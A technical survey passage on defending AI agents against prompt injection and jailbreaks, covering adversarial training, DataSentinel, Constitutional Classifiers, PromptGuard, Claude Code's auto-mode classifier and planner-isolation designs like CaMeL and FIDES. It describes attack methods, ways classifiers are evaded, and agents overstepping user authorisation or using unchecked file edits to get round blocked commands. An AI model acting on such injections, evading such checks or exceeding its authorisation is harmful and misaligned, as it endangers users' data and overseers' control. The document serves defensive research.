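| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Every measured rate is below the rate that independent attempts would give, and rounding could explain the gap only for Opus 4.7. The email contest fits the same pattern. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of failures would be about equal to its mean of 89, but the reported spread is ±426. The single-attempt rate does not determine the rate over many attempts, so a developer has to measure the rate at the number of attempts that matters. The formula is not a safe upper limit either, because an attacker who learns quickly enough could exceed the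 rate it gives.

An attacker who finds text that works can also reuse it. In an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included an instruction to send credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training process. The developer looks for the classifier that does best against the worst available wording:

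min over f of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here L is the training loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors. Training alternates between the two parts. The developer holds the classifier fixed and searches for wordings it misreads, then updates the classifier on those wordings with their correct labels, and repeats.

No search can cover all of A(x), so the classifier learns to resist only the attacks the search found and similar ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that models trained on hand-written attacks may not resist unseen ones, even in the same scenario, because people write too few kinds of attack. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), developers now commonly pair adversarial training with an automated attacker, often an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to produce successful injections. These attackers tend to produce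 similar attacks, and recent methods push them towards texts that differ on the surface. This may not be enough, since two texts can share few words but use the same strategy. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from such an attacker, but this training protects the model itself and does not produce a separate classifier.

### DataSentinel

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies a min-max objective to an injection detector based on an existing technique called known-answer detection. A program tells a detection LLM to repeat a random string (the key) and ignore the text that follows, then appends the untrusted text. If the key is missing from the output, the LLM has probably followed an instruction in the untrusted text, so the program flags the text.

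Known-answer detection asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads untrusted text, and flags the text if the key is missing from the output. A model that resists injections is a poor detector because it repeats the key whatever the text contains. In an adaptive test by Liu and colleagues, detection models defended with StruQ and SecAlign missed 99% and 95% of attacks, respectively. When used as the assistant, the same models still carried out the injected task in 5% and 4% of the missed cases. DataSentinel therefore trains its detection model to be easier to hijack.

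Let K(x) be the detection model's loss on repeating the key after reading x, which is small when it repeats the key. Let T(x) be the loss of the assistant's own model on the attacker's task, which is small when that model obeys. The objective is

min over the detection model of { average over attacks of max over x′ of [ −K(x′) − α·T(x′) ] + β · average over clean texts of K(x) }

The attacker picks x′ to make both losses small, so that the detector repeats the key while the assistant obeys the injection. The developer adjusts the detector so that K is large on attacks and small on clean texts. The constant α sets how much weight the attacker gives to the assistant obeying, and β sets how much weight the developer gives to avoiding false alarms. Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

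The training data were 500 news-summarisation tasks. In each of three rounds, the program picked one task to inject and searched for a single string that would connect it to all the others. This takes much less computation than optimising each attack separately. The program then made 500 updates to the detection model, Mistral-7B.

Liu and colleagues did the red-teaming themselves, using automated methods. They gave the attacker the weights of both models and the detector's instruction, but not the key. The table gives false negative rates for their strongest kind of adaptive attack, which optimises the whole text. The attacker's task was always to classify a text's sentiment as positive or negative.

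| Detection model | User's task is one of six others | User's task is also sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18–53% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary attacks | 16–43% | 96% |
| Fine-tuned with the min-max objective | 0–6% | 87% |

The last column shows the main remaining failure, which occurs when the attacker wants the assistant to do the same kind of task but get it wrong. The text then needs only misleading content, so the detection model has no instruction to follow. In the same way, an email that misstates a price could mislead an assistant comparing caterers. Liu and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

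DataSentinel raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts. With so few texts, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%, or 8,000 false alarms per million clean inputs. The texts also came from seven standard language datasets, whereas emails often contain legitimate instructions such as "please reply by Friday". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may flag harmless instructions.

Fine-tuning and running the checks take little computing. Fine-tuning took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $0.90 to rent. Each check took 1.6 seconds, compared with 15.3 seconds for the assistant's model to process a task. A detection model with 1 billion parameters took 0.7 seconds and missed 1% of the attacks in an ordinary test.

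Training against an adversary does not explain the whole result. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier, which answers "contaminated" or "clean", against the same kind of adversary. It flagged 30% to 72% of clean texts as contaminated, depending on the task.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have faced far more human attackers, but they detect harmful content (mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) rather than injected instructions. Their attacker is usually the user, who sees each answer and can adapt, whereas someone who plants an injection in a web page may never learn whether it worked.

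Sharma and colleagues generate the training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

1. An LLM without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on the list.
2. Programs translate and paraphrase these texts and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. An LLM that has read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes new attacks.
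4. The developers add harmless texts from contractors and fine-tune one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

This is a looser form of adversarial training than DataSentinel's, because the new attacks come from descriptions of known techniques rather than from a search for inputs that fool the current classifier.

Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak of the prototype, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic.

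Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a later version of its classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. That version increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In a public demonstration, 339 participants then spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attacks were easier in the demonstration than they would be in real use, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer counted and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

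Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trace the remaining failures to two kinds of attack. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and the other disguises the answer so that it looks harmless to a classifier that cannot see the question. Disguising the answer can also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

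The proposed remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. To save compute, a lighter classifier screens all traffic first and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, this first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score combines the outputs of the probe and the larger classifier. Red-teamers attacked four systems in turn. An attack counts as a vulnerability in the table if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

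| System | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Traffic refused | Added compute, relative to previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

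The clearest gain is the saving in compute. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and at most one about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the bounty rules and questions changed.

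Anthropic also describes the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table, for which Cunningham and colleagues measured the previous generation again, shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two-stage system without a probe refused less often than either of them.

Red-teamers in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The two-stage system had passed the same test, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A failed search is therefore evidence only that a defence withstood that much effort from those particular attackers.

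### What a sound evaluation reports

Evaluations should first report what the attacker knew. DataSentinel's attackers had the detector's weights. Sharma and colleagues' red-teamers had a description of the system and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once after feedback. Shire and Kim used fixed attacks with no feedback. A low success rate for an attacker without feedback does not carry over to one who has a copy of the classifier.

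The number of attempts matters just as much. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, reports how often attacks succeed on the first attempt and how often they succeed at least once in repeated attempts, over 1,024 cases for each target. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how success grows with repeated attempts.

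Evaluators should also define success, starting with the unit they count. Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards, including classifiers that scan untrusted content, lowered the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, whereas the older safeguards lowered it only to 7.6%. These rates are shares of attacks, so if every environment received all 100 attempts, a rate of 1.4% could still mean that the attacker succeeded at least once in every environment.

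An injection that a detector misses can still fail, because the model may ignore it. *Confidently Wrong* therefore measures how often working models comply with the injections, then subtracts how often they show the same behaviour on the documents without them. The grader can also be wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful red-teamers mostly exploited the scoring, by rephrasing questions into harmless ones or producing very long answers that matched many of the grader's criteria.

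The false positive rate must come from the same system, at the same threshold, as the attack results. Sharma and colleagues' 4,720 hours of testing were on a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but the 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a later version with different training data and thresholds. Anthropic's announcement of the Chrome safeguards gives no false positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless pages the improved classifiers flag. *BrowseSafe++* measures false positives on pages without attacks, but generally leaves out cases in which the detector refused to answer or gave a malformed reply. In those cases, a deployed system still has to block the page or let it through.

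## Choosing what the classifier sees and decides

The same sentence can be a request when a user types it and an attack when it arrives in a supplier's email. A detector that receives only the words must give both the same label, and more training data cannot fix this. The sender is a necessary feature, as the attacker's address is in the invoice example.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrails, the checks on what enters or leaves an AI system, take authorisation into account. Each of its 40 scenarios presents one operation under four states of authorisation. A guardrail that judges only the operation gives the same answer all four times, whether or not anyone has permitted it.

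### A narrower target for PromptGuard

Meta's first PromptGuard tried to detect goal hijacking, meaning any text that would turn an agent away from its user's goal. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) reports that this caused too many false alarms because the detector had no information about the user's goal or the application's purpose. Meta therefore limited PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions or imitating its special tokens. These techniques use similar wording whatever the user's goal is, so a classifier can often detect them from the text alone.

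Meta tested both versions on a private set of English prompts from sources outside the training data.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.980 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

The first two detectors have almost the same AUC, so they rank attacks above harmless texts about equally well overall. They differ in how many attacks score below the highest-scoring harmless texts. PromptGuard 1 gave 1% of the harmless texts higher scores than 79% of the attacks, so a threshold that limits false positives to 1% misses 79% of the attacks.

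The test set contains only jailbreak techniques, the target Meta chose for PromptGuard 2, so the comparison favours the new version. Meta also changed the training data, the loss function and the tokenisation, so the narrower target may account for only part of the gain. Outside tests show fewer false alarms, but PromptGuard 2 missed most of the indirect injections in Fomin's benchmark, many of which use no jailbreak technique.

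Meta leaves those attacks to a second guard, AlignmentCheck, which uses a large language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran both guards on recorded AgentDojo sessions from ten models.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
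| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

If the two guards missed attacks independently, about 1.2% of attacks would succeed against both. The measured rate was 1.75%, which suggests their misses overlap somewhat. The sessions contained only one style of attack, and because they were recordings, no attacker could adapt to the guards. AlignmentCheck takes more computing time and leads to fewer completed tasks, because it reads the whole session with a large model.

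### What auto mode's classifier receives

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. It originally asked permission before each of these actions, but users approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic concluded that many users had stopped paying attention. In March 2026 the company described auto mode, in which classifiers make these decisions instead.

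The agent may read and search files without a check by the action classifier, because this changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because the user can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends any permission rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, since commands under such a rule would skip the classifier.

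A separate probe scans each tool result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning and passes the text on. After a false alarm, the agent still gets the document, with an unnecessary warning. With a detector that blocks text, like those in Liu's tests, a false alarm can end the whole task.

The action classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results because injected instructions mainly arrive through them. As in the caterer example, the classifier can block a theft without reading the text that prompted it.

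Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages, because a hijacked or overconfident agent could argue for its action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it. AlignmentCheck relies on the text that Anthropic removes. An agent's reasoning may reveal a hijacking before any harmful action occurs, but it may also contain a convincing justification for that action. No published test compares the two designs on the same sessions.

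Anthropic did compare three versions of its own classifier.

| Input to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| User's messages, tool calls, agent's messages and tool results | Worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request |
| Tool calls only | Fewest missed actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for |
| User's messages and tool calls | The version that Anthropic chose |

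The company gives no figures for these comparisons. It suggests that the longest input did worse because a short transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.

The chosen version cannot tell where a value came from. If the user asks the agent to pay a deposit to the account in the caterer's email, the classifier sees a proposed payment to an account number the user never typed. It can't tell whether the agent got the number from the email or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injections.

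The design also assumes that the user's messages express what the user wants. When an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier at the handover, while it can still compare the instructions with the user's own words. It runs the classifier again on the second agent's actions before the results go back, because an injection may have taken over that agent while it was working.

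A real user can also pass on an attacker's words. In the February exercise, an employee pasted in a researcher's disguised prompt. Anthropic notes that a classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the request to send credentials came from the user. The company concludes that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking access to the credentials file or to unknown network addresses, would have prevented the theft.

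### Two stages and 52 cases

The action classifier works in two stages. Stage 1 is told to block when in doubt and answers yes or no in a single token. If it blocks, stage 2 reads the same prompt, except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning, and either confirms or lifts the block. The system can reuse most of stage 1's computation because the rest of the prompt is identical.

Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. An action is overeager if the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

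| | Ordinary tool calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Let a₁ be stage 1's false positive rate and a₂ the share of its false alarms that stage 2 confirms. Let m₁ be stage 1's false negative rate and m₂ the share of correctly blocked actions that stage 2 releases. Then

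false positive rate = a₁ × a₂

false negative rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Based on the table, a₂ is about 0.05, so stage 2 removes about 95% of the false alarms and cuts wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40. It also releases about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data thefts that stage 1 had caught. Stage 2 can't catch an action that stage 1 missed, so stage 1 has to be more cautious.

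The 17% corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, too few for a precise estimate. (The 6.6% is not a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over repeated runs.) A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula for the interval is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

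With 9 misses in 52 overeager actions, the interval for the miss rate runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The same formula gives an interval of 0.3% to 0.5% for the false positive rate, which is narrower because the sample of 10,000 calls is much larger. Anthropic would need about 600 overeager actions to estimate a 17% miss rate to within three percentage points.

The 52 cases are also not a random sample of dangerous actions. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it misses those that nobody noticed.

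In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrote the shared history of the code. The request made this look authorised, but it did not cover that much damage. Anthropic reports that every prompt change that would fix this had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. The user's messages give the classifier the evidence it needs about authorisation, but the classifier still has to interpret it correctly.

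Even a 0.4% false positive rate adds up in long sessions. If false alarms were independent, an agent that made 200 harmless calls would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Auto mode therefore returns the reason for the block to the agent, which usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user to step in.

The classifier also cannot stop actions the system never sends to it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* summarises a stress test in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. Agents often used such edits to achieve the same effect when the command-line tool they expected was missing. The stress test counted these edits as misses.

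### Making auto mode the default

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a study comparing the classifier with human reviewers.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a prepared environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Once per session, the program replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode. The published figures imply the following counts.

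| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is good evidence that people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

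The study is weaker evidence about how a careful developer would do. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the 52 overeager actions, where the classifier had trouble with ambiguous consent. The comparison included no harmless commands, so it does not measure how often either reviewer would have stopped useful work.

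Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in the work they were doing and how cautious they were.

In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The added context resembles the attribute in the invoice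 example. Uploading code to the team's private repository may be routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak, and a program can look up whether the repository is public.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. Because so few attempts succeeded even without auto mode, the test could show little about what auto mode adds. Attempts in the same scenario may also succeed or fail together. If so, the evidence is closer to 72 independent trials, and no successes in 72 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

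The programmer Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for independent confirmation of the injection results. No attacks in Trajectory Labs' fixed test set had succeeded, but later that month, as Willison reported, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. Rehberger recommends that developers run unattended agents in an isolated environment with limited network access and no credentials.

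### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Auto mode hides untrusted text from the action classifier, but the agent still reads it and can be hijacked by it. In 2023 Willison proposed a dual-model pattern that also hides the text from the model that chooses the actions. As *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a privileged planner model reads the user's request and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model's answers are stored in variables, which the planner can pass to tools without reading their contents.

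This prevents an injection from changing the plan, but the attacker may still be able to influence the data in it. For instance, if the plan is to reply to whoever wrote the email, the text may supply the wrong address. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses this problem. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, CaMeL's planner writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy, such as a rule that confidential files may go only to people already allowed to read them.

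FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar records called labels. It hides a tool result only if the result's label is more restrictive than the label of the text the planner has already read, so the planner can still read trusted fields directly. FIDES also lets the planner limit the quarantined model's answers to a fixed type. Constrained decoding enforces this by allowing the model to generate only tokens that fit the type's format.

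Suppose the user writes, "Read my caterer's latest email, and if it proposes a tasting, put it in my calendar." The email contains a proposed date and the hidden sentence about forwarding invoices. The steps below adapt a similar task from Costa and colleagues.

| Step | What the planner does | What the planner reads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls the email tool | The variable name #email |
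| 2 | Has the quarantined model check whether #email proposes a tasting, with "true" or "false" as the only answers | The variable name #proposed |
| 3 | Opens #proposed | true |
| 4 | Has the quarantined model extract the date and time from #email in a fixed format | The variable name #when |
| 5 | Calls the calendar tool with #when | Confirmation that the event exists |

The program replaces #when with the actual date and time just before the calendar tool runs. The hidden sentence reaches the quarantined model in steps 2 and 4. Even if that model follows its instruction, it cannot forward anything and can output only "true", "false" or a date and time. The planner never receives the sentence, so nothing prompts it to call a tool that forwards invoices.

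The strictest rule lets the planner act only on trusted information. Step 3 breaks it because the caterer's text determined whether the answer was "true". Costa and colleagues relax the rule for such answers because they consider a single true-or-false value unlikely to carry an injection. A value with n possible settings carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a true-or-false answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among the 63 one-hour slots in a calendar running from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., seven days a week, carries at most about six. Free text has no such limit, so FIDES keeps text from untrusted sources out of the most sensitive tool arguments.

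Jacob and colleagues let the planner read more of these restricted values. Their quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. They argue that none of these can contain an instruction. The argument is strongest for short lists and numbers within a narrow range. A very long number could in principle encode a sentence, so a developer should also limit the size of numbers, just as Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent decoding attacks.

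The quarantined model in this design is an intent parser with a very short list of intents and slots. As in the placeholder systems for sparse data, the planner works with names in place of values, but here the developer hides the values because they may be hostile.

### What the design guarantees

If the labels are correct and the user's request is genuine, untrusted text can add a tool call to the plan only through the restricted values that the developer allows the planner to read. Rewording an injection does not weaken this guarantee, because it does not depend on recognising an attack. The program can also enforce rules about individual arguments. In FIDES, for example, a developer can require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source while allowing the message itself to depend on a web page.

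These rules work only if the labels follow each value. In an email example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such systems, the quarantined model extracts the recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address is still marked as untrusted when the planner's program passes it to the sending tool, so a policy can refuse it. A network sandbox cannot make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible message.

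Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers only the direct copying of confidential data. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about that data. Preventing this would stop the agent from using many ordinary tools after it had read anything confidential.

The design does not ensure that the values are correct. If the caterer's email gives the wrong date, or an attacker changes the date in it, the quarantined model returns a valid but wrong date and the user misses the tasting. A false "no" at step 2 has the same effect. A quarantined model that summarises emails may return an empty summary because one of the emails contains an instruction to do so. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their definition of prompt injection, but acknowledge that it can still make the agent less useful.

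The harm from a wrong value depends on which tool receives it. A wrong date in a calendar is an inconvenience, but an attacker's account number in a payment sends them the money, and a format check won't catch it. The developer can require account numbers to come from the user's saved contacts, but the assistant then can't pay a new supplier without asking the user.

Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. Whoever wrote the email the model reads can then influence which task runs. Every task on the list should therefore be acceptable even if an attacker picks it, or the policy has to restrict the tasks' arguments, for instance by fixing who may receive a forwarded email.

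In one of Jacob and colleagues' test systems, an online shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner uses the median of each score across the reviews. A single dishonest review can barely move a median, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews can set it.

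### The cost in completed tasks

Jacob and colleagues tested their design on three agents. The shopping agent handled 500 requests, the calendar agent negotiated meeting times by email for 100 pairs of people, and the bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real software problems.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
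| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce the performance of the first two agents, because a few scores or time slots contain all that the planner needs. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often with the defence. Its quarantined model reduces a bug report to a category, a difficulty estimate, and a list of file and line numbers, so the planner never receives the report's explanation, which often matters for the repair. Finding suitable fields for this agent also took considerable trial and error, which a developer would have to repeat for each new kind of task.

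Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They left out the restricted answer types because they found them unnecessary for most of these tasks, so the results mainly measure the effect of the variables and policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. Its last column is the plain average of the other four.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
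|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 8% is over an ordinary agent under the same policies. Compared with an agent that has no protection, FIDES completed 34 points fewer tasks, but it stopped every attack, whereas 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues reclassified after checking by hand.) A stronger planner reduces the loss in completed tasks. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with variables.

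Some of the loss is unavoidable under these policies. In 5% of the office tasks and about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file. The planner has to read the file to follow it, and the policies then block the payment because the planner has read untrusted text. The planner can't tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones any better than a detector can.

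FIDES lets the planner make this trade itself. In a follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the planner's instructions allow it to load a variable's contents into its own context when the quarantined model's answers are not enough. Consequential actions after that break the policy. The developer can refuse them, ask the user, or pass them to an action classifier and accept its error rate. Asking the user works only if it happens rarely, since people in Anthropic's study who had already answered 50 requests refused only about one dangerous command in twenty.

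## Thresholds, calibration and monitoring in use

Operators have to set the threshold of a detector or action classifier before traffic arrives, but researchers often set theirs afterwards. Liu set each detector's threshold on the same harmless tool results used to measure its false positive rate, and notes that this favours the detectors because it can't be done in deployment.

### Choosing a threshold

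Developers usually choose the threshold on a validation set, which is labelled text kept out of both training and the final test. One rule is to pick the threshold with the best F1 on that set, as Shire and Kim did for the detectors they trained. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) used the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless texts, and found that the models with the best overall ranking were not always the best at low false positive rates. F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the validation set. If half of the set is attacks, the threshold with the best F1 can produce far more false alarms than would be acceptable when attacks are rare.

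The other rule starts from the false positive rate that the operator can accept, α.

1. Collect harmless texts that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Score all of them.
3. Sort the scores.
4. Set the threshold τ so that a share α of the scores lies above it.

The threshold τ is the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores. An operator can set it without having seen any attacks, and this threshold then determines the detector's recall.

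Suppose an operator scores 1,000 harmless emails and wants a false alarm rate of 1%. The threshold is the 11th-highest score, so that exactly ten emails score above it. Because ten is a small sample, the true rate on emails of the same kind could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on the one or two highest-scoring emails. If 100 texts per million are attacks, the false alarm rate must be below 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. To confirm a rate that low, the operator would need about 30,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

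### PromptShield at very low false positive rates

*PromptShield* provides a benchmark and a detector built for such low false positive rates. It argues that a company protecting one application only needs to separate that application's normal inputs from attacks, while a model provider also screens ordinary chat. Injections are very unlikely in chat because users have no reason to attack themselves, and the volume is so high that even a small false positive rate flags many harmless messages.

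The researchers trained their detector on 20,000 texts and tested it on about 24,000 from other datasets. For their detector and every competing detector, they chose a threshold for each target rate instead of using the default of 0.5.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
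| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

PromptGuard has the best AUC of the four older detectors, but InjecGuard detects more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The DeBERTa version of PromptShield falls from detecting 31.5% of attacks to none because no threshold below 1.0 gave a false positive rate as low as 0.05%. Larger models tend to detect more attacks, but a FLAN-T5 model with 751 million parameters detected 55.6% at a 1% false positive rate, while one with 223 million detected 70.7%.

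The default threshold of 0.5 would have been a poor choice for PromptGuard. At that threshold, it flagged 2.9% of harmless texts and caught 22.8% of attacks. It still flagged 1.8% of harmless texts at 0.999, and that rate fell to about 1% only at 0.99988.

These figures favour PromptShield in two ways. Its training and test attacks come from similar templates with different wording, and the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, though they write that they should have used the validation set. The low false-alarm rates are also based on few texts. If about half of the test set is harmless, a rate of 0.05% is six false alarms. At 100 attacks per million texts, even a detector that achieved 47.5% recall at that rate would raise about 500 false alarms for every 48 attacks it caught.

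### The same threshold on new traffic

The quantile rule controls the false positive rate only for texts like those used to set the threshold. *PromptShield* includes a small test of this. The researchers trained one version of the detector without chat data, set its threshold to flag 0.05% of harmless application inputs, and ran it on chat. It flagged 0.32% of the chat inputs, more than six times the target. The version trained on chat flagged 0.06%.

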